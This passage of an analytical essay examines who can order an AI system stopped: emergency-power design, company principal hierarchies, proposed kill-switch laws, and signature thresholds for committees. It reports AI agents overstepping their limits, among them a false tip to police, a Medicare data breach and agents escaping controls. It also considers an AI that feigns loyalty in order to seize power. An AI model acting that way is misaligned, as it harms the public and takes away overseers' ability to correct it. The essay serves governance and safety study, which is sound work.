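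The case that emergency powers are needed is also strongest in the first days. Legislatures have acted within days or weeks when pressed, and one that has had two months to meet can pass a law of its own. About 70 countries never declared an emergency over COVID-19, although several of them may have used decrees that had the same effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book on emergencies, that very little is known about whether emergency rule achieves its aims.

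This favours emergency powers that take effect immediately and expire soon. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), law professor Ilya Somin argues that presidents treat these powers as blank cheques. He wants short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Congressional deadlock now allows emergencies to continue, but it would cause them to lapse if presidents needed approval from Congress to extend them.

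### Whether the public is still the principal

A public that delegates its power remains the principal if it can take the power back without the delegate's consent. By that test, the Roman dictatorship in its early centuries kept the Republic in charge, because the dictator's authority expired whether or not he agreed. Ackerman's design would also keep the public in charge, but the American arrangement does so only partly. Majorities in Congress voted to end the border emergency, and the president continued it. The public's remedy was the next election, in which most voters were also deciding on many other issues.

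As with an AI, it matters how long a fault takes to correct. Delegation shortens $T$, the time needed to correct the original fault, but a bad delegate is a new fault with its own $T$. An expiry date that the delegate can't move caps this second $T$, for example at three days for the mayor or six months for a dictator. The cap helps only if the delegate can't do irreversible harm before then. A president who may dissolve parliament, postpone elections or rewrite the constitution might need only a few weeks to do such harm, so limiting the delegate's powers is as important as limiting their term.

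If the delegate's job is to command an AI, the most important limit on his power may be that he can stop the AI but not steer it. He might still stop it wrongly, which could do great harm if it runs hospitals or power stations. But if he could steer it, he could turn it against the legislators who are supposed to end his mandate, and a perfectly obedient AI would help him.

The AI also has to know when the official's emergency powers end. If the law sets a date, the AI can check it and treat any later order as unauthorized. If the powers last "for the duration of the emergency", the AI has to ask someone whether the emergency continues, and under many constitutions that would be the official giving the orders. Legislators who draft powers to shut down AI systems can avoid this problem by setting an end date and giving a body other than that official the power to extend it.

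## Who can order an AI system stopped in 2026

No parliament or electorate can send an order directly to Claude or ChatGPT. Each system gives priority to instructions from the company that trained it, then to those from the businesses and people who use it. A public that wants to stop one of these systems has to act through the company, or through someone who controls the computers, network or electricity the system depends on.

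### Whose instructions prevail

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version gives Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude usually trusts them in that order. If they disagree about safety, which includes whether people may retrain Claude or shut it down, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

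An instruction from a single employee, however senior, does not count as a decision by Anthropic's official processes, and Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company. Claude does not have to count votes, because Anthropic settles its disagreements internally and gives the model one answer, as a committee does when its secretary sends out a signed result.

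Anthropic claims the authority to stop Claude because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and because a model that chose a different overseer for itself would already be behaving dangerously. It does not claim to be especially wise. The public has a part in this arrangement because it makes the laws, but a legislature that wanted Claude stopped would have to give the order to Anthropic.

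Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes orders to stop from orders to act. Claude may refuse to help with something it finds seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks. It may argue against a shutdown, but it should not resist one by lying, sabotaging work or copying itself to other computers.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, sets out a chain of command. The December 2025 version has five levels of authority. OpenAI's fundamental rules are at the top, and no message can override them. The lower levels, in descending order, are rules that OpenAI can change through system messages, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and defaults that context can easily override. The model is not allowed to adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown.

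When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails. That rule suits one person who changes her mind, but when five people share an account it brings back the AAAAB problem, because one later request for B overrides four earlier requests for A. The five would need to agree on a voting rule and tell the model about it, or send their instructions through one person.

The two companies prepare their models for different failures of authority. Anthropic considers cases where Claude's usual principals have lost control, for instance because thieves have stolen the model or an employee is training it without permission. If Claude has strong evidence of this, or of extreme misconduct by Anthropic's official processes, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not resist shutdown or look for a better principal. OpenAI's chain of command deals more with forged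 authority. Text in a web page or an attached file has no authority by default, and a user gains none by claiming to work for OpenAI.

A principal may also stop responding. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid losing time while it waits by putting its question to a person, keeping its choices reversible and getting on with other work. Claude should be more willing to pause just before a destructive action. If nobody seems to know that a process is still running, Claude may bring it to an orderly close. OpenAI wants a model that works with a lot of autonomy to agree on the limits of the job beforehand, including a time when it will stop unless somebody renews the agreement.

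Both rules concern silence from the person who set the task. Silence from the company's leaders is normal, because standing instructions cover nearly everything a model does. If Anthropic's directors spent a month arguing about whether to withdraw Claude, their silence would seem no different from usual, and Claude would keep answering questions.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A model that obeys its company obeys whoever controls the company, and in November 2023 it was briefly unclear who controlled OpenAI. On 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Four of the six board members made the decision, without Altman or the company's president, Greg Brockman. They needed nobody else's approval, and they told Microsoft, the largest investor, only shortly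 before the announcement.

Over the next few days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

The order was completely specific, and the board had the legal right to give it. It failed because the board could not run the company without the employees. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* takes the episode as a sign that people who saw an AI slipping out of control might not even try to shut it down.

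The comparison with Altman's firing is imperfect because he had loyal colleagues and the board gave them little explanation. A model could also be taken offline within hours, before anyone had organised a letter. But a long shutdown of a company's main product would threaten the same jobs, shares and contracts, and a board that expected another revolt might hesitate to order it.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, testified in 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the board also looks slower if the count starts from when he began considering it.

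OpenAI has since given a small committee a narrower power. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general when the company restructured in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. This lets a committee principal order a stop when it is least disruptive, because customers have not yet built anything on an unreleased model, whereas other services already relied on Compound's payouts.

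### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between two small groups, an arrangement Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) after the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. Through their own company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

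If the trustees decided that Claude was dangerous and had to be stopped, they would have to persuade the board or wait until they could change it, because their main power is to choose directors. The board would then have to instruct the chief executive, or replace him, and the staff would have to carry out the order. This might take only an afternoon if everyone agreed. If they met resistance, the trustees would find, as OpenAI's board did, that their authority depended on people who had not elected them.

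Because of the founders' share, the public cannot become a principal by buying stock. If every other shareholder voted to suspend Claude and the founders voted against, the motion would lose by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. The founders must decide among themselves how to cast the share, so a committee of seven can outvote any number of investors. They lose this control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow amendments to it.

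A narrow principal like this can act quickly, but it can also misuse an obedient AI. The public's immediate problem is that it has no vote in either group.

### Who acts at each step

Governments' authority over companies does not give them a quick way to stop a particular AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, considers what would happen if American officials decided that an AI had escaped its operator's control and that they had to cut its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and legally.

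Cutting the electricity is the last of six steps in the report, which assigns each step to somebody different:

| Step | Action | Who acts | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | The developer, or the firm running the system | Nobody may be watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily or cancel its accounts | The developer or cloud provider | Somebody has to know which accounts it uses |
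| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | The developer may not control every computer that runs it |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the firm that rents out the space | There are many private parties to reach, under unsuitable or untested legal powers |
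| 6 | Cut the power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | There is no swift lawful route, and backup power may keep the site running |

Private companies control the first four steps. A government can become involved at the fourth by going to court, but it has a larger role only in the last two. Colgan and colleagues expect any compulsory shutdown to go through the courts, with cutting power from the grid as a weak fallback.

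In their main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from its developer, adapts it and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system. Even if the model's written rules gave the developer the final say, the developer could still have no way to switch off this copy. Officials would have to turn to the firm, and if the firm could not or would not act, to the provider of the rented capacity.

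One reason the earlier steps may fail, according to the report, is that the people involved may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. This can happen even if the machine is not hostile and the company is willing to act. The problem is again decision latency, and it is harder here because the developer, the firm, the landlord and the government have no common voting rule.

The obstacle to cutting off an AI system's power is mainly legal, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains. The people who wrote the power system's rules did not foresee that an industrial site might need to be disconnected immediately because its computers were harming people thousands of miles away. The best-known federal emergency power over electricity, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, was written to keep supplies going. As *The President and the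 Power Grid* describes, it lets the Department of Energy order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission facilities in a war or an emergency. The department used it to support the Campbell plant in Michigan, which state and federal regulators had already found unnecessary for a reliable supply.

Stopping an AI system in a known place can be physically easy. In Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says a local cut-off is probably trivial, because "you literally unplug a cable." He thinks local measures could have dealt with the incidents so far, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. When someone is within reach of the cable, the order takes seconds to deliver, and most of the delay comes from establishing who may give it.

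In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an off switch, which they define as the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand in many countries at once. The Brown report found that the United States lacks the legal means to do this even for a single building.

In their report, Colgan and colleagues are concerned with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, one bad enough to stop but perhaps not bad enough to make a utility manager break the law. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilisation. The gap in the law also hardly matters if the company that runs the system cooperates. Nobody knows how often a company would refuse, but Vermeer points out that shutting down a system has competitive and operational costs, so companies have weak incentives to use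 a switch even where one is easy to build.

Even a government with the legal power would need to turn "stop the AI" into a specific command. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, written with colleagues at a Georgetown University research centre, list what it would have to find out:

- where the incident is coming from
- which measure, or combination of measures, would halt it with the least disruption
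- who controls that measure, and how to contact them
- how to check that it worked.

People who all want a stop can still disagree about the second item. Disconnecting one chip affects almost nobody else, but disconnecting a data centre may take down a hospital's records along with the faulty system. Some people who favour the narrow order will oppose the broad one, so a minister may face the same difficulty as the residents' assembly with its buses.

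Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that chips could be designed to run only while they regularly receive a message from the authorities, perhaps every minute. If no message came, the chips would stop by default. No legislature could vote every minute, so an official or a machine would have to send the messages. If a machine sent them automatically, the chips would run until somebody decided to switch that machine off, and officials would again have to agree on a stop order.

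### American proposals for a switch

Lawmakers began to propose shutdown powers in earnest in 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in mid-September, Hall reported. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", in the words of its title.

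Requiring a company to have an off switch does not give anyone else the power to make the company use it. The requirement helps if the company otherwise could not stop its own system, but it does little if the company could stop the system and prefers not to. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some of the proposals would also let government officials order a shutdown, which would make those officials a principal.

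What would justify such an order is less settled. Feldgoise and colleagues describe the proposed switches as a way to interrupt an "ongoing harmful or unwanted incident", which could cover anything from a data leak to an attack on a power station. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would use a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues, by contrast, think current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

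Both criticisms can be right, because a bill may name an official without clearly stating the conditions for acting or giving the official anyone to call. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues were still writing about proposals, and Congress does not appear to have enacted any of them by early December 2026.

### Why the British government refused

The main British proposal was more definite about who would decide. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State, a government minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, during "an AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which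 he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The amendment alone would not have created the power. The government would still have had to make the regulations, and a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to. If the minister also judged whether an emergency existed, one person would have both declared the emergency and acted on it, as in France.

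*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. A week later, the Cabinet Office opposed a last-resort power, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects calls for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its spokesperson added that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), quoting the BBC, says the proposal could still go through Parliament but was unlikely to become law without the government's support.

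The government's argument is strong for systems that run in another country. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States. But Sobel's clause covered shutting down data centres and the systems in them. If a faulty system in a British data centre were disrupting British hospitals, a minister's order to shut it down could be useful even if it did not stop AI elsewhere.

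In October the government sought a different power, tabling an amendment on the 19th to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new clause in the same bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers would help the government notice a fault, but finding one would not entitle a minister to order a shutdown.

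Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries should unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The principle does not specify which humans would give the order to stop a system, and humanity as a whole is about as diffuse as a principal can be. As of early December, Britain does not appear to have adopted a last-resort power.

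Earlier in 2026, while Keir Starmer was still prime minister, the Trump administration blocked people outside the US, including British users, from two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that Starmer's government asked for an exemption and that one source put its chances at zero. The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop them. It still shows that an executive can exercise authority over a company's AI without a new kill-switch law, and that people abroad can be affected without having any say.

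### When the people affected find out

These powers help only after somebody notices the fault. In July 2026, during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting this took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam. After finding this and other unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

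An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Two or three months is longer than most of the committees and legislatures described earlier took to make a decision once they knew of a problem. In these two incidents, the police and the Australian government had nothing to decide because nobody had told them. The hypothetical purchasing system that loses 10,000 dollars an hour would lose 14.4 million dollars in 60 days, nearly three times the amount that bankrupts the company.

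The delays may have had different causes. The two months in Philadelphia include both the time Anthropic took to detect the tip and the time it took to report it. The Australian interval runs from the breach to when the government learned of it, so it does not show how long OpenAI took to notice. A company can correct a fault it knows about while the public is still unaware, but if the public learns of faults only from the company, it cannot respond until the company reports them.

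One of the American proposals described by Rep. Lieu's office would shorten the reporting part of the delay. Companies would have to report incidents to a federal department within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. If both met their deadlines, Congress would hear of those incidents within nine days of the start of the seven-day period. That would be much faster than three months if the company already knew about the fault, but the proposal would not help with faults the company had not detected.

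OpenAI is trying to reduce the time it takes both to detect a problem and to decide how to respond. It overhauled its response system after agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with another AI watching the agents. Such a monitor might stop an agent long before any official heard of the problem. OpenAI would still decide what counts as severe, and a single false message to a police website might not qualify.

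## Ways for a large group to correct an AI faster, and their costs

The simplest way for a public to respond quickly is to put one trusted person in charge of the AI. That person needs no quorum and can word an order in seconds. But if the AI accepts every correction from that person, it will be no wiser or better than they are.

### The trouble with one person in charge

Rulers have always depended on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce orders and officials to collect taxes, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse to take part. If AI systems could do this work and all of them obeyed one person, other people's refusal would no longer matter. That person wouldn't have to hold office. An engineer who secretly trained a widely used model to be loyal to himself might have the same advantage, and so might a company head with sole access to a model far more capable than anyone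 else's.

A coup of this kind could also end with the AI in power. Plotters whom most people oppose could not recruit many humans to oversee their AI, so they would have to trust it. If the AI had only pretended to be loyal, it could keep power for itself.

Harms accepts that his CAST proposal fails without a good principal. He has imagined various governments choosing five people for their wisdom, benevolence and stability. The AI would follow the group's consensus, and institutions such as courts would handle disputes among its members. When a reader doubted that governments would choose such people, Harms replied that he did not trust the world's governments to agree on anything, let alone this.

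He thought he could trust some small groups, and expected to have a good chance of finding one if he had a year, plenty of money and freedom from pressure. He would ask people he already trusted, look for names that came up independently, and favour older people who had been through great pressure without changing much. But he doubted that he could do this reliably if others were trying to deceive or pressure him, as they probably would be if the group were going to command a superintelligent AI. If nobody could find suitable principals, he would halt research into more capable AI.

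Some critics conclude that no AI should be unconditionally corrigible. They want an AI to accept a correction only if its designers would have wanted that correction had they known enough, so that it could refuse a dictator. Such an AI would share the weakness of CEV, because if it was wrong about what its designers would have wanted, it could refuse a correction it needed. The critics answer that people already need an AI with good enough judgment to refuse a dictator. But people want to be able to correct an AI mainly because they can't yet tell whether its judgment is that good.

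Anthropic's rules for Claude avoid part of this dilemma by letting the model refuse to help but forbidding it to resist a shutdown. A public can set a similar limit on the people who give orders by letting a few of them, such as emergency officials, stop an AI but not steer it.

### Few to stop, many to steer

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that some AI systems serving a committee might require everyone to agree to a shutdown, while others might let any one stakeholder order it.

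*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) combines several thresholds in a plan for a single American project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. Any staff member who feared imminent, extreme danger could trigger an initial halt through one named contact. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to give a civilian-led board a safety case, a documented argument that resuming would not create intolerable risks. The board would take reversible decisions by simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by a larger majority.

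Aviation regulators already require less evidence to ground aircraft than to return them to service. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after the second of two crashes and before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The order set no date for the fleet's return. The regulator lifted it 20 months later, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly again.

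Something similar happened after the United States ordered a stop to foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried officials, and restored access in stages ending on 1 July. No law prescribed these steps. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, policies and company frameworks and found that none specified who may let a stopped system run again, or on what evidence.

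If a wider body has to approve the restart, the rules need to settle whether the stop stays in force while that body argues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let a technical body change the limits on AI development. After an initial period, a change would lapse unless a council of governments approved it, and any member could veto it. If the technical body tightened a limit because of a new danger, one government could therefore restore the looser limit. A stop that stays in force until the wider body lifts it avoids this problem, but it lets the few who ordered it keep the AI off for as long as the others cannot agree to lift it.

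Quick review is a possible compromise. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days. The order would stay in force during the review. Perez would also have each order expire unless fresh evidence justified renewing it, and state the conditions for resuming operation.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose a public appoints a committee of 12, the size of Arbitrum's council. Each member has a 60 per cent chance of answering an urgent call within an hour. Each also has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to give a harmful order for private gain. If the members are independent of one another, the chance of getting at least $m$ signatures within the hour is

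$$\sum_{k=m}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{12-k}.$$

Replacing 0.6 with 0.05 and 0.4 with 0.95 gives the chance that at least $m$ members are corrupt.

| Signatures required | Chance of getting them within an hour | Chance that corrupt members could supply them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 46% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 2% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 67% | About 1 in 2 million |
| 9 | 23% | About 1 in 2.7 billion |

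If a stop order needs nine signatures, the committee will fail to stop the AI within an hour in more than three-quarters of emergencies. If it needs only three, the committee can nearly always act, but there is a 2 per cent chance that enough members are corrupt to stop the AI for their own purposes.

The same 2 per cent would be much more worrying for a steering order, because three corrupt members could turn the AI against everyone else. Requiring nine signatures makes this very unlikely. Collecting them takes longer, but a steering order can usually wait once the AI has stopped. If each member has a 95 per cent chance of answering within a day, the committee has a 99.8 per cent chance of collecting nine signatures in that time.

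A high threshold also makes an order easier to block. If an order needs nine signatures, four members can block it by refusing to sign, and the chance that at least four are corrupt is about 0.2 per cent. Blocking an order that needs only three signatures would take ten members. Harms's panel of five would act by consensus, so one corrupt member could block an order to stop the AI.

These figures depend heavily on the members being independent of one another. If one president appointed all 12, they might be corrupt together. In the extreme case, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them are corrupt and a 95 per cent chance that none are, so requiring nine signatures is no safer than requiring one.

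*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) finds a related weakness in overseeing an AI far more capable than people. Checks that work separately in ordinary institutions start to fail together, because they all depend on people understanding what the AI is doing. A false report from the AI that fools one member might fool all 12. Members would be more independent if separate bodies appointed them and they had separate sources of information.

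Even a threshold of one does not ensure that somebody will act. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing and trapped him. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to press the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody pressed it within about two minutes. One better outcome doesn't prove that the campaign worked. Still, a committee whose members all expect someone else to act may need drills and a named person on duty.

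### Pausing when nobody answers

The committee would not have to order a stop if the AI ran only while the members kept renewing its permission, as the chips Nitzberg suggests would. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule for silence. A driver who ran over a small warning explosive on the track had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

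Renewal also lets a minority stop the AI, as Ackerman's escalator lets a minority end an emergency. If renewing permission takes nine of the 12 signatures, any four members can end it by refusing to sign.

The main cost is accidental pauses. With the same committee, and members who answer at random, the results would be:

- Nine signatures every hour would leave the AI idle about 77 per cent of the time.
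- Three signatures every hour would cause about 25 accidental pauses a year.
- Nine signatures every day, with a 95 per cent chance that each member answers within the day, would cause slightly less than one a year.

The daily rule is more convenient, but the AI could malfunction for nearly a day before its permission expired. Frequent renewal also encourages people to sign without checking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately. If members have renewed the AI's permission 300 times without incident, their next signatures may not be evidence that they checked anything.

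The pause has to be enforced by something the AI cannot change, such as the chips it runs on or the accounts it uses. As the earlier calculation showed, an AI that defers only to gain information has little reason to wait for a principal who seldom replies.

### Slowing the AI to the group's pace

If a group cannot shorten $T$, the time it needs to correct a fault, it can try to lengthen $W$, the time before the harm is irreversible. Perez suggests that the law require an interval between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a computer system would keep deleted files recoverable. The delay has to hold back the AI and not the people correcting it. The DAO's delay held back the attacker, while Compound's held back the people trying to fix the fault.

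Delaying everything an AI does would hold up far more work than delaying only its riskiest actions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 payments a day for a company, ten of them too large for the company to risk losing, and the AI's overseers need a week to respond to a fault. Holding only the large payments for a week would keep 70 waiting at any time, while holding every payment would keep 7,000 waiting.

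A faulty AI might still do great damage through many payments too small to be held up. A cap on total daily spending limits this damage. If the AI can spend at most $c$ a day and a correction takes $T$ days, the company can lose at most $cT$. The hypothetical company with the faulty purchasing system would go bankrupt after losing 5 million dollars, and its board needs a week to act. A cap of 700,000 dollars a day would limit the loss to 4.9 million, even if the hourly loss would otherwise keep doubling.

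An agent may also send messages, change records or persuade people, and these actions are harder to cap than spending because money is easy to count. They are also difficult to undo. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to. Perez recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them, so that people can at least tell what the earlier state was.

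Competition also makes waiting periods hard to maintain. A bank that holds large transfers for a week will lose customers to one that settles them at once, unless the law requires both to wait. Some delays are also dangerous. An AI defending a hospital's network against an attack can't wait a week before blocking the attacker, so any law requiring delays needs exceptions, which a faulty AI might wrongly apply to itself.

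### Who may change what

Hudson's method for making goals corrigible leaves people to decide which channels can carry a correction. Hudson warns that someone could use those channels to replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves "limited private interests", and calls for care over who may use each channel and what they may change. Voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies could set these limits.

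One of Hudson's experiments shows why that choice matters. A program crosses a grid towards a target, and tiles on its way may send it a signal to shut down. Some signals come through a designated channel and others do not, and the program can press buttons that disable either kind. It is meant to disable the undesignated signals and accept the designated ones. Hudson's method produced this behaviour at a high rate, while the other training methods almost never did. If the public had no designated channel, an AI could block the public's attempts to correct it and still count as corrigible, just as the program does when it disables undesignated signals.

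The town with the AI-run buses might divide the powers like this:

- Any three members of a 12-member panel may suspend the AI, which brings in the emergency timetable.
- Nine members may restart it unchanged.
- Only the council may change what the AI aims for.
- Only a referendum may change who holds these powers.

The panel then cannot vote itself control of the timetable, but it could still gain some influence over it. Three members could threaten to suspend the AI every Monday until the council restored their favourite route. People who can stop an AI repeatedly can partly steer it, so the town might also limit how often the same members can suspend the AI without the council's agreement.

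The division suits what each body can judge. Rost argues that the authority to override an AI must rest with identifiable human institutions and must not require abilities they lack. A panel of residents can tell that the buses have stopped coming, but probably not whether a retrained model will run them properly.

These limits also need a reliable way to identify who is giving an order. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. Perez therefore wants something independent of the agent to verify each command and carry it out. Barnett and Scher treat the security of an international off switch as an open problem, because hackers, officials attempting a power grab or a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other people's systems.

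### What a false stop costs

A low threshold makes mistaken stops more likely, even if everyone is honest. Suppose each of the 12 members wrongly sees an emergency on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. If one signature were enough, the committee would stop the AI needlessly about every nine days. Requiring two would lengthen that to about five months, and requiring three to about 13 years. But a misleading alarm that reached all 12 at once could produce three signatures on the first day.

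How many false stops are acceptable depends on what the AI does. Let $C$ be the cost of a stop, $D$ the harm it prevents if the fault is real, and $p$ the chance that it is real. Stopping is worthwhile on average if $pD > C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{D}.$$

Suppose that a fault would do 100 million dollars' worth of harm. If stopping a writing assistant costs 1 million, the committee should stop it when the chance of a real fault is above 1 per cent. If the AI schedules treatment in a region's hospitals and stopping it costs 40 million, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. An alarm with a one-in-ten chance of being real would justify stopping the assistant but not the hospital system. (All the figures are invented, and deaths are harder to price than lost sales.)

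If the hospitals have a backup that can provide essential care without the AI, so that a stop costs only 5 million, the committee can act on any alarm with more than a 5 per cent chance of being real. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services. Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing, and finds no such duty in existing law. A Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have made developers consider the risk to critical infrastructure before a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

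Stopping a system can also cause an accident. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train full of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

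An AI that balances an electricity grid may similarly be preventing harm. "Stop" is not a specific command for it unless somebody has already worked out what the AI should hand over, to whom and in what order. Three frightened committee members can't work that out within an hour, so the low threshold is safe only if engineers have already prepared and tested the handover.

The costs of a stop may continue after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued another with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

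There is more evidence about failures to stop an AI than about needless stops. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, which supports making stops easier. But a database of harms can include only stops that people failed to make or made too late, and would probably omit a well-behaved AI that somebody switched off for no good reason. Railways, which have long let passengers raise the alarm, do record needless stops, and one British operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018.

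### The three principals compared

The four arrangements help a population mostly by letting a committee act first or by giving the population more time. The table compares the principals without those arrangements, for an AI that obeys every valid order.

| Principal | Speed | Specificity | Error | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Seconds if present and decisive, but no order at all if absent or hesitant | Can word any order alone | Nobody else has to notice a mistake | One corrupt person can both stop and steer the AI |
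| Committee | Hours to days, depending on how many members must take part | Can give stop and steering orders if it has a voting rule | Members can catch one another's mistakes unless they all rely on the same false information | Depends on the threshold and on whether the members are independent |
| Population | Usually weeks to years | Can answer a yes-or-no question, but needs somebody to draft anything more detailed | Many people may notice a fault, but few will check the wording of a correction | Hard to corrupt a majority, but whoever writes the question or controls the channel has great influence |
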